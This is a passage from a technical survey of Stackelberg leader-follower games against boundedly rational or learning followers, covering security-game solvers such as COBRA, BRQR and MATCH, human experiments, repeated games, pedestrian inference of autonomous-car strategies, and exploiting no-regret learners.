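Its second assumption concerns what people believe about the leader. Psychologists have found that people who know nothing about a set of events tend to treat them as equally likely, and then revise this view too slowly as evidence arrives. This is an anchoring bias. If the leader has $n$ actions and plays action $i$ with probability $x_i$, COBRA assumes that the follower perceives

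$$x'_i=\frac{\alpha}{n}+(1-\alpha)x_i.$$

A follower with $\alpha=1$ ignores the evidence, and one with $\alpha=0$ sees the true probabilities.

Let $R_{ij}$ and $C_{ij}$ be the leader's and the follower's payoffs when the leader plays $i$ and the follower plays $j$. COBRA solves

$$\max_x\;\min_{j\in S(x')}\;\sum_iR_{ij}x_i,\qquad S(x')=\Big\{j:\;a-\sum_iC_{ij}x'_i<\varepsilon\Big\},$$

where $a$ is the highest payoff that the follower thinks it can get. The follower chooses according to the perceived probabilities $x'$, but the true probabilities $x$ determine the leader's payoff.

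To make this a problem that standard software can solve, COBRA gives each response a variable $q_j$ that equals 1 if the follower might choose it and 0 if not. It then maximises a guaranteed payoff $\gamma$ subject to

$$\gamma\le\sum_iR_{ij}x_i+M(1-q_j),\qquad \varepsilon(1-q_j)\le a-\sum_iC_{ij}x'_i\le\varepsilon+M(1-q_j),$$

where $M$ is a very large number. The second condition forces $q_j$ to be 1 for every response within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The first then keeps $\gamma$ at or below the leader's payoff from that response. When $q_j$ is 0, the large $M$ switches the first condition off.

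In the small game, with $\alpha=0$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, COBRA chooses $p=0.5$ and guarantees the leader 3.5. The guarantee falls by a third of a point for each extra point of $\varepsilon$, down to 3 at $\varepsilon=2$. For larger $\varepsilon$, COBRA can no longer rule out c, so the leader always plays a, which guarantees only 2. Always playing a is the leader's maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case over all follower responses.

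Anchoring moves the leader in the opposite direction. A follower with $\alpha=0.25$ keeps playing d until $p$ reaches 0.72, because it perceives this as 0.67. The leader can therefore get 3.72, more than against a perfectly rational follower. But if the follower sees the true probabilities, it plays c and the leader gets 1.72. Raising $\alpha$ therefore relies on the follower making a particular mistake, whereas raising $\varepsilon$ protects the leader against follower errors.

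The two parameters do not separate limited cognition from limited information. Suppose a rational person starts out believing the probabilities are equal and gives that belief as much weight as $k$ observations. After $n$ observations, this person's estimate follows the same formula with $\alpha=k/(k+n)$. Shading estimates towards equal probabilities is therefore clear evidence of bias only when people have been told the exact probabilities.

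### Three pirates and eight doors

Pita and colleagues tested COBRA with a computer game modelled on the airport and its eight terminals. Three pirates, who together act as the leader, guard eight doors, and the player tries to steal a treasure from behind one of them. For each door, the player can see the reward for a successful theft and the penalty for being caught, as well as the pirates' corresponding rewards and penalties.

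Before choosing, players saw 0, 5 or 20 examples of where the pirates had stood, or the exact probability that a pirate guarded each door. The researchers used four sets of payoffs. They chose three so that small departures from the predicted response would hurt the pirates. The fourth made the game zero-sum, so a follower's mistakes could only help the leader.

The experiment compared COBRA with the standard solver used at the airport (DOBSS), the maximin strategy, and guards placed at random. It also included COBRA without anchoring and COBRA with the same $\alpha$ for every number of observations. COBRA used $\varepsilon=2.5$ throughout. 218 people played 2,960 games, with 40 responses for each combination of strategy, payoffs and observations. In the main experiment, players started with \$8, gained or lost 15 cents per point and earned \$13.09 on average.

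The first set of payoffs shows most clearly why the standard strategy did badly. The table gives each door's average payoff when players know the exact probabilities. The players' figures follow from the pirates' published figures.

| Door | Standard: player | Standard: pirates | COBRA, fixed α: player | COBRA, fixed α: pirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −5.00 | 1.0 | −5.00 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −0.97 | 0.7 | −0.30 |
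| 3 | 1.4 | 0.36 | 3.1 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 1.4 | −1.38 | 0.3 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 1.8 | −0.30 |
| 6 | 1.0 | −1.00 | 1.0 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.39 | 2.2 | −0.30 |
| 8 | 1.4 | −4.57 | 0.5 | −3.32 |

Under the standard strategy, six doors are equally good for the player. The solver assumes that the player will pick door 7, the best of the six for the pirates. Only 12.5% of players did so, the share expected from random choice among eight doors. The pirates averaged −2.19, worse than the −1.63 that the maximin strategy guarantees.

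COBRA makes door 3 the most attractive to players because the pirates lose little from a theft there. It also equalizes the pirates' payoff across the four other doors that it predicts will tempt players. When players saw the exact probabilities, 95% chose one of these five doors, and the pirates' average payoff was −0.33.

This is strong evidence that the standard strategy is fragile. It is weak evidence that the players reasoned badly, because the best and worst doors under that strategy differed by only 0.38 points, or less than six cents. A perfectly rational player would have been equally happy with door 8, where the pirates lost 4.57 on average.

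COBRA's advantage depended on the payoffs and on how much players knew about the leader's strategy. With no observations, it did significantly better than the standard solver in the first three sets of payoffs. With some observations or exact probabilities, the version with fixed $\alpha$ significantly beat every other strategy in the first two sets combined. In the third set, where departures hurt the pirates least, the results with 5 and 20 observations were inconclusive. When players knew the exact probabilities in that set, the standard solver did significantly better than all the others, with an average of −1.5. In a later test with 40 new players, COBRA with $\alpha=0.5$ averaged −1.35.

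Pita and colleagues had expected $\alpha=0$ to work best when players knew the exact probabilities. In follow-up tests, intermediate values did better in all three games that were not zero-sum. They suggest that people struggle to compare doors when the guards are spread too evenly. If so, $\alpha$ is now a tuning parameter and no longer measures how people perceive probabilities. Trying several values and reporting the best one also favours COBRA over the standard solver, which has nothing to tune.

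### Gradual mistakes instead of a cut-off

COBRA treats a response just inside the limit $\varepsilon$ as a serious possibility and one just outside it as impossible. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, use the noisy-rational formula from the driving example instead, so that people become less likely to make a mistake as it becomes more costly. Their method is called BRQR, for "best response to quantal response". If $q_j(x)$ is the probability that the attacker chooses target $j$ and $U_j(x_j)$ is the defender's payoff there when it guards $j$ with probability $x_j$, the defender maximises

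$$\sum_jq_j(x)\,U_j(x_j).$$

In the small game with choices a to d and inverse temperature $\lambda=3$ ($\beta$ in the driving section), the leader's best $p$ is 0.36. The follower then plays d with probability 0.94, and the leader gets 3.24 on average. At the standard solution, $p=2/3$, the follower plays each response half the time and the leader gets 2.67 on average.

The sum can have several local maxima, so BRQR runs a local search from many random starting points and keeps the best result. Both the planner and the follower are therefore limited. More random starts would improve only the planner's search, while a different $\lambda$ would change only the model of the attacker.

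Yang and colleagues recruited players online and showed them the exact probabilities. Strategies based on noisy responses earned the defender significantly more than COBRA did. A variation that gives extra weight to the least guarded target did even better in some games.

The results for BRQR and COBRA were less conclusive when players had limited observations. In *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games* (2011), Pita, Yang and colleagues showed players only five examples of the guards' positions and added anchoring to BRQR. In the main comparison, 37 people played, split between two pairs of payoff sets. BRQR earned more with anchoring than without in all four sets, and more than COBRA in three, but none of these differences was statistically significant. For each payoff set, the study also tested eight settings of BRQR, with or without anchoring,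 but only five of COBRA, so BRQR had more chances to get a high score by luck.

In the fourth set, COBRA's best average was 0.42 and BRQR's was 0.38. One version of BRQR did much worse because it underestimated how well the players would choose. The researchers had estimated $\lambda$ by maximum likelihood from choices in an earlier round, and without anchoring the estimate was 0.12, which describes a player who chooses almost at random. This version therefore guarded gate 4 only 15% of the time, even though the gate was then worth about 6.4 points to an attacker, and half of the 18 players attacked it.

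*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) proposes MATCH, a method that needs neither a cut-off nor an estimate of $\lambda$. When an attacker makes a mistake, MATCH limits the defender's loss to $\beta$ times the attacker's own loss. In the small game, if the follower switches from d to c, the follower loses $2-3p$ and the leader loses 2, so $\beta=4$ again gives $p=0.5$. The Coast Guard's system uses MATCH. In later experiments, MATCH did better than BRQR, and a quantal-response model with more parameters then did better than MATCH once there was enough data to fit it.

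### Followers who look only a few moves ahead

In games with several moves, people may also fail to think far enough ahead. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, model a follower that searches $k$ moves ahead, as a simple chess program does. The follower gives a rough score to each position where the search stops, then picks the move with the highest expected score, assuming that it will also choose well at its own later moves within the search. At its next decision, it searches again from the new position.

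In the sponsor and developer example from the opening section, the developer's rough score affects when the sponsor should end the project. Against a developer with full foresight, the sponsor ends the project at once and gets 3. Suppose instead that the developer looks only one stage ahead and scores an unfinished project at 3.5. It stays, because leaving would bring it only 3, and the sponsor carries on until date 1 and then collects 5. If the developer's score is 2.5, it leaves, and the sponsor should end the project at date 0, as before.

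A leader rarely knows these scores. Kroer and colleagues let the leader specify a range for each score, then find the commitment that does best under the least favourable scores in those ranges. A sponsor who knows only that the score lies between 2.5 and 3.5 would end the project at once and take its 3. The optimisation problem grows no faster with the size of the game than it does when the scores are known.

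The same approach protects a leader who is unsure of a fully rational follower's payoffs. If the leader's estimate of each follower payoff in the small game could be off by 0.25 in either direction, the leader should choose $p=0.5$. This is the same value COBRA gives for a follower who may choose a response up to $\varepsilon=0.5$ worse than the best one.

Kroer and colleagues consider short-sightedness a reasonable assumption for opportunistic criminals and for large numbers of adversaries. They also apply it to biological adaptation, which generally responds only to present conditions.

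### Anchoring over several moves

*Sequential Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Karwowski, Mańdziuk and Żychowski, 2022) extends anchoring to games with several moves. It applies the bias separately at each of the leader's decisions, so small distortions accumulate. Suppose a guard chooses between two moves five times and picks the first with probability 0.9 each time. The chance of five first moves in a row is 0.59. A follower with $\alpha=0.5$ perceives a probability of 0.7 at each step, and so 0.17 for the whole sequence. If the bias applied once to the 32 possible sequences instead, the follower would perceive 0.31.

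Multiplying the distorted probabilities makes the leader's problem nonlinear, so the usual exact solvers cannot handle it. Karwowski and colleagues compare two approaches. One simplifies the model of the follower until an exact solver works. The other keeps the full model and searches for a good strategy by random sampling or simulated evolution.

The approximate searches modeled the follower's full bias, and they earned the leader more than exact solutions of the simplified model did. However, the follower in this comparison was a program built to have exactly this bias. The searches also handled larger games. Both finished all 75 games with roughly ten million positions, while one exact solver finished 17 and the other finished none.

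The researchers then recruited mathematics and computer science students to play five-step games against three leader strategies. One assumed a perfectly rational follower, and the other two used the full and simplified anchoring models. Players could study the leader's probabilities for 15 minutes before a game. The analysis covers 16 games and 1,056 rounds. Leader payoffs could range from −1 to 0.2.

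The leader averaged −0.106 with the full anchoring model, −0.110 with the simplified one and −0.137 with the standard strategy. Karwowski and colleagues report a p-value of 0.187 for the full model against the standard strategy. A paired t-test on the 16 published averages gives about 0.06, which is also not significant at the usual 5% level. Two of the 16 games account for about three quarters of the difference.

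The leader caught players at the targets more often with the anchoring strategies, but caught more of them elsewhere with the standard strategy. Players may have underestimated how well the leader guards the targets, but the researchers proposed that explanation after seeing the results.

### Choosing actions that reveal the follower

A leader that meets the same follower repeatedly can estimate a model of the follower as it plays. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, study a leader that chooses actions partly to learn from the follower's responses. The follower responds according to the noisy-rational formula. The leader knows the rationality coefficient $\lambda$ and the general form of the follower's cost, but must learn the cost's parameters.

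After each round, the leader finds the parameters that make the observed responses most likely. It then picks the next action by minimising

$$\text{expected cost}-\rho_t\times\text{expected information},$$

where the weight $\rho_t$ shrinks to zero over time. Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the likely responses depend on the unknown parameters, supplies the second term. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true parameters and, when costs are quadratic, that the leader's actions converge to the Stackelberg equilibrium. In 300 simulated games of 100 rounds, the exploring leader got closer to the equilibrium in the early rounds, and a leader that did not explore later caught up.

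A simple quadratic game shows how the leader could learn $\lambda$ as well. If the follower's cost is $\frac12qv^2+ruv$, its responses to the leader's action $u$ have mean $-ru/q$ and variance $1/(\lambda q)$. If $r$ is known, the leader can estimate $q$ from the mean and then $\lambda$ from the variance. A larger $u$ makes $q$ easier to estimate, but once $q$ is known, the leader can improve its estimate of $\lambda$ only by observing more responses, because the variance does not depend on $u$. If $r$ is also unknown, the leader cannot separate $\lambda$ from the scale of the follower's costs using the responses.

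In such quadratic games, the leader does not need $\lambda$ to choose its action. In the last stage of the trolley game, a noisy follower still pushes the best amount on average, with variance $1/(4\lambda)$. This variance adds $1/(4\lambda)$ to the leader's expected cost whatever the leader does, so the leader's best push is still −0.2. In the door game, random errors do change the leader's strategy, because the follower switches between separate options and the leader's payoff jumps with each switch.

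### Does a local solver describe a limited mind?

The solver of Li and colleagues considers only small changes around one path, to reduce the planner's computation. A busy driver might also consider only small changes, but this approximation does not model limited cognition. The solver assumes that the follower makes the best small adjustment to every small change by the leader and foresees how both players will act at every later stage.

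The trolley game is a clean test because quasi-policies are exact there, so the local solver returns the true feedback equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the follower's first push covers 57% of the distance left after the leader's push, because the follower considers both stages. A follower who thinks only about the current stage covers 50%. The solver predicts 57% no matter how little computation it uses.

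The wrong prediction matters more for the leader's forecast than for its choice. A leader that expects a far-sighted follower pushes 0.182 and expects a cost of 0.182. If the follower is short-sighted, the actual cost is 0.234. Had the leader known this, it would have pushed 0.231 at a cost of 0.231, so the mistaken model adds only 0.003 to its cost. Random errors don't change the best push either, so in smooth games, unlike the game with the pirates' doors, a local solver can give good advice even if it describes the person poorly.

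The two limits can occur in any combination:

| | Follower responds optimally | Follower is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Planner solves its model exactly | Backward recursion, DOBSS | COBRA, limited lookahead |
| Planner approximates | Local feedback solver | BRQR, random search with anchoring |

The best argument for treating the local solver as a model of human psychology is that people may adjust locally. A driver slightly ahead of a merging car may speed up a little, see that this helps and continue, without ever considering dropping back. In the previous section, the local solver predicted that the follower would speed up. That prediction would be right for such a driver, even though dropping back was the better option.

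People may also plan only a second or two ahead, and a solver with a short horizon would have the same limit. Such limited planning would be consistent with Sadigh's remark that people do not solve games in everyday tasks.

Even so, the modeller would have to add a model of the driver's behaviour to the solver. The starting guess would have to reflect how drivers behave, rather than assume that nobody steers or accelerates. Shortening the horizon makes both the leader and the follower short-sighted, and both still foresee everything within it. To represent a short-sighted driver facing a far-sighted car, the modeller can remove the later stages from the follower's cost function alone. The solver can handle that change, but the modeller would need observations of drivers to know how far ahead they look.

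The experiments with people do not settle this. The door games have only one move, and switching doors is never a small change, so they cannot show whether people adjust locally. The Warsaw games have several moves, but all three leader strategies assumed a follower who plans to the end of the game. The driving study with ten people did not measure how far ahead drivers think.

A laboratory version of the trolley game could test the horizon by measuring whether people's first push covers 57% or 50% of the remaining distance. If one person's pushes varied with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 17 first pushes would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A game with two separate local solutions could test local adjustment by starting people near the worse solution and recording how many move to the better one.

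## Repeated games against a follower who learns

Suppose the duopoly from the opening section lasts ten years and nothing carries over from one year to the next. In the tenth year, the leader produces 6 and the follower 3, whatever they did before. In the ninth year, neither firm can change the tenth year's profits (18 for the leader, 9 for the follower), so they produce 6 and 3 again. The same argument applies to every earlier year. In any repeated game with a known last round, the feedback equilibrium is to play the one-shot leader-follower solution every round.

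This argument holds only if the follower breaks ties by a fixed rule. If an indifferent follower chose its last response based on the leader's earlier actions, it could reward or punish the leader for them, which might change play in the earlier rounds.

### Four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

A leader who commits to a rule that depends on the history of play can do much better. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) shows this with the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

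Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so in the feedback equilibrium both defect in every round. Over four rounds, each gets 4.

Now let the leader commit to a schedule that it will follow as long as the follower cooperates. If the follower ever defects, the leader will defect for the rest of the game. The follower still defects in the last round, when it has nothing left to lose, but until then it cooperates under each of these schedules:

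| Leader's schedule | Leader's total | Follower's total |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment (feedback) | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperate in all four rounds | 9 | 14 |
| Defect twice, then cooperate twice | 13 | 8 |
| Defect three times, then cooperate once | 15 | 5 |

Under the last schedule, the follower gets nothing for three rounds and 5 in the fourth. It accepts this because defecting immediately would earn it 1 per round, or 4 in total. In a game of more than five rounds, a single reward of 5 at the end would be too small to keep it from defecting.

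The leader can get slightly more by cooperating in the last round with probability 3/4. The follower then expects exactly 4, and the leader gets 15.25 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. No commitment gives the leader more. The follower can always secure 4 by defecting throughout, so the leader must leave it at least that much, and the leader loses least by doing so in the last round. Giving the follower an extra point there reduces the leader's payoff by a quarter of a point, compared with two thirds of a point in an earlier round.

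In the tax example, neither the threat nor the reward was credible. Here the leader's threat to defect is credible, because defecting is always its best action in the current round. The leader needs commitment only for its promise to cooperate. Without commitment, the follower expects the leader to defect at the end and has no reason to cooperate before then.

### A good commitment for any number of rounds

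Collina and colleagues turn this idea into a method for any two-player repeated game. The method first finds the lowest payoff per round to which the leader can hold the follower. It then solves a linear program for the mix of action pairs that gives the leader the highest average payoff while giving the follower at least that minimum. In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimum is 1. The leader defects on a cooperating follower two thirds of the time, and both cooperate the rest of the time, so the leader averages 13/3, or about 4.33. No commitment can beat this average, because a follower who got less than 1 per round would not be making a best response.

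The players have no shared random signal to choose the next pair, so the leader announces a fixed sequence that uses each pair in roughly the right proportion. The sequence starts with the pairs that are worst for the follower and ends with the pair the follower likes most, so at every point the follower has more to lose by deviating than it could gain.

In the 11-round sequence, only the leader defects in six rounds, both players cooperate in three, and only the follower defects in two. The leader gets 39, or 3.55 per round. The paper's figure is equivalent to 3.64 because of an arithmetic slip. A better schedule for 11 rounds would have only the leader defect in eight, both cooperate in two, and only the follower defect in one. The leader would then get 46, and the follower would get 11, the same as from defecting throughout.

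The construction works better in longer games. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the leader's average payoff over $T$ rounds falls short of the linear program's value by at most $2N/T$, where $N$ is the smallest number of rounds in which the ideal proportions give whole-number counts. In this example $N$ is 3, but it can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

A second method avoids this by drawing the sequence at random from the ideal mix and then adjusting it so that the follower still complies. Its error does not depend on the number of actions but shrinks only in proportion to $1/T^{1/4}$. Halving the error bound takes twice as many rounds with the first method and 16 times as many with the second. Some shortfall proportional to $1/T$ is unavoidable. In the 11-round game, the best schedule's total payoff is 5/3 short of 11 times the ideal average.

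The follower also has to compute its best response. Collina and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard for leader programs in general, but against the program they construct, the follower only has to follow the announced sequence.

With three players who commit in turn, the planner's problem becomes hard too. Suppose the first two players each name one of $n$ towns on a map. The third can accept, and then all three get 1. It can instead guess a town that neither of them named, or a road that does not touch the first player's town. It gets $n/(n-2)$ if the guess is correct and nothing if it is wrong, and the first two players get nothing either way. To keep the third player accepting, the first player picks uniformly at random from half of the towns and the second from the other half. Each town is then named with probability $2/n$, so guessing a town gives the third player exactly 1 on average.

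This works only if the first player's half includes at least one end of every road, and deciding whether such a half exists is NP-hard. Repeating the game does not help, because the third player can judge each round separately. Collina and colleagues show that approximating the first player's value is also NP-hard, even when the permitted error shrinks only as a small root of the number of rounds.

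### A car whose strategy pedestrians have to infer

These commitments work only if the follower knows the leader's rule before play begins. A pedestrian facing an autonomous car has usually seen only how such cars behaved before. In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023) study a leader that draws its action from the same probabilities in every round. The follower does not know these probabilities and best-responds to the frequencies of the leader's actions it has observed.

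In their main example, a car either stops or proceeds while a pedestrian waits or crosses. The car's payoff comes first.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Car proceeds | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

If the car stops with probability $p$, the pedestrian expects $2p$ from waiting and 1 from crossing. A pedestrian who knows $p$ waits whenever $p$ is above one half. The car therefore does best by stopping just over half the time, which earns it almost 1 per round.

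A pedestrian who has seen the car only once will cross if it proceeded then. With $p$ just above one half, this happens nearly half the time, and the car's expected payoff is about −1.5. Karabag and colleagues call the difference between the two payoffs the inferability gap, which is 2.5 here.

If $W$ is the probability that the pedestrian waits, the car's expected payoff is $(1-p)(10W-8)$. The car therefore does better than by always stopping only if the pedestrian waits more than 80% of the time. This gives the following payoffs:

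| Probability of stopping | After 1 observation | After 5 | After 9 | If the pedestrian knows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | −1.42 | −1.38 | −1.35 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | −0.80 | −0.47 | −0.27 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | −0.13 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The car needs to be more predictable when pedestrians have observed it fewer times. Stopping with probability 0.6 becomes better than stopping with probability 0.75 only after about 50 observations.

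### How long the gap lasts

For a fully rational follower, Karabag and colleagues bound the gap after $k$ observations by

$$\frac{1}{d(x)}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i x_i(1-x_i)}{k}},$$

where $x_i$ is the probability of the leader's action $i$, $d(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest strategy at which the follower's response changes, and payoffs are scaled to a range of 1. The sum measures how random the leader is. It is zero for a leader that always does the same thing, which the follower understands after one observation.

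The bound is loose for strategies near a switching point. For a car that stops with probability 0.6, it exceeds the full range of payoffs until the pedestrian has made 24 observations. A similar bound for noisy-rational followers does not depend on $d(x)$, because their responses change gradually. This second bound grows with the follower's rationality, since a follower who chooses nearly at random hardly uses its observations.

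The gap can last for many rounds. If the pedestrian's payoffs stay the same but the car gets 1 when it proceeds while the pedestrian waits and 0 otherwise, the car's best payoff against an informed pedestrian is one half. Karabag and colleagues prove that any strategy within $\varepsilon$ of this best payoff has a gap of at least $\varepsilon$ until the number of rounds reaches the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, their formula guarantees this gap for about 250 rounds, while a direct calculation for a car that stops with probability 0.51 gives about 10,000 rounds. The gap lasts because the pedestrian needs a long record to distinguish a stopping probability of 0.51 from one of 0.49, which calls for the opposite response.

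A leader can avoid most of the gap if the players' interests are nearly the same or nearly opposite. If they are nearly the same, one fixed action serves both players well, and the follower learns it immediately. If they are nearly opposite, the follower's errors mostly hurt the follower. This is why randomness hurts a patroller less than the car, which needs the pedestrian to understand its behavior.

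### Twenty-four people at a junction

Karabag and colleagues first tested their analysis in simulations. Against a nearly rational pedestrian who knows the car's strategy, the car did best by stopping with probability 0.53. When the pedestrian had to infer the strategy, this one still earned less on average after 100 encounters than more predictable ones. In 10,000 random games with four actions per player, strategies penalised for randomness had the higher average payoff for about the first 45 rounds.

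They then recruited 24 people to drive in a simulator, using the same payoffs. The drivers approached a T-junction where an autonomous car on the through road either stopped for them or kept going. There were six types of car, with stopping probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. Each person met two types, 15 times each, so about eight people met each type.

The car that stopped with probability 0.6 lost points on average and did worse than those that stopped with probability 0.75 or 0.9. This matches the calculation above, in which a car with $p=0.6$ does not break even until about the 17th observation. Most people initially guessed 50% and moved away from it gradually, much like the anchoring in the security games. Cars that rarely stopped did better than predicted, apparently because people tended to stop anyway. The groups were small, and the paper reports no significance tests.

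### Steering a follower who averages the past

Karabag and colleagues assume that the car draws its action independently each time. A car that planned its sequence could do better against a pedestrian who looks only at frequencies. Suppose it stops in the first round and then alternates between proceeding and stopping. Whenever it is about to proceed, it has stopped in more than half of the rounds so far, so the pedestrian waits. The car gets 2 every second round and never has to brake for anyone. It averages 1 per round, the most it could get from a fully informed pedestrian. A real pedestrian would probably notice the pattern, though.

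This pedestrian is a mean-based learner. Such a learner works out what each of its actions would have earned on average against the leader's past play, and rarely chooses an action whose average is clearly worse than another's. More precisely, if an action's average is more than $\gamma$ below the best, the learner plays it with probability at most $\gamma$, and $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Several standard learning algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions with better records.

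Many of these algorithms also have no regret, meaning that in the long run they earn at least as much per round as the best single action would have. As *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains, a leader can bring any no-regret follower to the one-shot Stackelberg outcome by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round. The follower then faces an unchanging environment and learns the best response.

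Sometimes the leader can do better than that. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that against a mean-based follower with two actions, the leader cannot get more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. With three actions, it sometimes can. Here is a game where this happens, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower plays a | Follower plays b | Follower plays c |
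|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the follower knows the leader's probabilities, the leader can get at most 0. The follower is willing to play c only if the leader plays up at least half the time, and the leader's gains from c then disappear.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the follower always plays the action with the best record, starting with a. The leader plays up 50 times and then down 50 times. After the first half, the records of a, b and c are 5, −50 and 0. Action a loses its lead within a few rounds, and b only catches up with c at the end of the second half. The follower therefore plays c for at least 44 rounds, and the leader gets at least 88 points. The follower's total is about 0, and it would also have earned 0 by playing b or c throughout, so it has almost no regret.

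Finding the best such sequence is generally hard. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee the leader an average payoff per round within a certain constant of the best sequence's, even if the leader knows both players' payoffs and the follower's exact learning rule. Their proof covers a broad class of mean-based learners and lets the leader use mixed actions, while an earlier proof covered only multiplicative weights. The problem is easy in zero-sum games, where the leader can best-respond to the follower's current probabilities in each round. Its total then falls short of the best by at most the follower's regret.

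### Why finding the best strategy can take exponentially long

A leader that does not know the follower's payoffs has to learn the follower's responses by playing. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) construct games in which this takes exponentially many rounds in the number of leader actions, even if the leader only wants to get close to the Stackelberg value.

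In these games, the leader has to learn how the follower responds to each of the leader's actions. The follower reveals its response to an action only when that action makes up a large enough share of the leader's past play. Otherwise, it prefers safe actions, which earn the leader nothing. Suppose the required share is 90%. After testing one action, the leader must make the history ten times as long to test the next. If the first test takes one round, testing ten actions takes a billion rounds.

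The difficulty comes from the follower's long memory. Brown and colleagues show that some other no-regret algorithms, such as online gradient descent, adapt quickly when the leader changes its behaviour. Against these algorithms, the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the number of responses the leader needs to observe, and that number of responses is manageable in most games of interest.

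### Searching close to the current average

Against a follower with a long memory, the leader can cheaply test only strategies close to its own past average. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, therefore look for a strategy that no small change would improve much. Let $U(x)$ be the leader's payoff when it plays with probabilities $x$ and the follower makes a best response. A strategy $x$ is an approximate local Stackelberg strategy if

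$$U(x')\le U(x)+\varepsilon\delta\quad\text{whenever }\|x'-x\|_1\le\delta.$$

The distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. This definition is stricter than Li and colleagues' definition for trajectories, which only required the follower's response to be locally best. Here the follower considers all its actions, and only the leader searches locally. It does so because distant strategies take too many rounds to test, not because the planner lacks computing power.

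The leader's strategies divide into regions, one for each response of the follower. The leader's payoff is linear within each region but can jump at the boundaries between them.

1. Play any strategy until the follower's choices are a reliable guide to its best response.
2. Move the average towards the best point in the current region, as far as its boundaries are known.
3. If the follower's response changes on the way, go back and forth to locate the boundary, add it to the map and choose a new target.
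4. When no worthwhile improvement remains inside the region, look for all the regions that touch the current point.
5. If one of them gives the leader a clearly higher payoff, move into it and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

The fourth step is the hardest, because a neighbouring region may be so thin that random probing would almost never hit it. Once the algorithm has found one boundary, it searches only along that boundary, which has one dimension fewer, then along the intersection of the boundaries found so far, and so on. This makes a thin wedge between two regions much easier to find.

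The car can use this method without knowing the pedestrian's payoffs. It starts with a record of mostly stops and proceeds more often until the pedestrian begins to cross, which shows that the boundary is at one half. The car does worse when the pedestrian crosses, so it stays on the side of the boundary where the pedestrian waits.

### How the running time grows

With $m$ actions for the leader and $n$ for the follower, the number of rounds is at most of the order of

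$$\mathrm{poly}\!\left(m,\,n,\,\frac{1}{R_{\min}},\,\log\frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}}\right)\cdot e^{1/(\varepsilon\delta)}.$$

It is polynomial in both players' numbers of actions, but exponential in the precision. The number $R_{\min}$ comes from an assumption that every region contains a strategy that plays each of the leader's actions with probability at least $R_{\min}$. The number $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how clearly the boundaries between regions differ, and is close to zero when many boundaries nearly meet at one point.

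Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use smoothed analysis to argue that such coincidences are rare. They start from any follower payoffs, even ones chosen to defeat the algorithm, and add a small independent random error to each payoff. With high probability, $\sigma_{\min}$ is then large enough for the bound to remain polynomial in $m$ and $n$. This assumption is weaker than assuming the whole game is random, but it excludes games whose rules create exact ties.

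The exponential factor again comes from the follower's memory. After $t$ rounds, one more round can move the average by an amount proportional to $1/t$, so the number of rounds grows exponentially with the length of the path the average must travel. To show that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct games with a winding path of about $1/\varepsilon$ small regions. The leader's payoff rises along the path, and the only local optimum is at the end. Any algorithm needs at least $e^{C/\varepsilon}$ rounds on average in these games, for some constant $C$.

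For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem requires games with at least 100,000 actions for the leader and 100 for the follower, so it does not rule out faster methods for small games. The algorithm's guarantee is weak at that precision, because with $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$ the exponential factor alone is $e^{100}$, or about $3\times10^{43}$. The paper reports no experiments on how long the algorithm takes in practice.

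### What a local optimum can lose

A local optimum may be far worse than the global one. In the following game, the leader's payoff again comes first:

| | Follower plays a | Follower plays b | Follower plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays left | 1, 3 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Leader plays right | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 10, 3 |

The follower plays *a* if the leader plays right less than a third of the time, *b* if between one third and two thirds of the time, and *c* if more than two thirds of the time. A leader that always plays left gets 1, and playing right slightly more often lowers its payoff. The local search therefore stops there, although always playing right would earn 10. The loss has no upper limit, because the 10 could be replaced with any larger number.

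The follower remembers the first attempt, so the leader cannot start afresh from a different point, as an ordinary local search usually would. After 1,000 rounds of left, the leader would have to play right 2,000 times, earning nothing, before the follower became willing to play c. The leader knows that its own payoffs include a 10, but it does not know in advance whether the follower will ever choose c.

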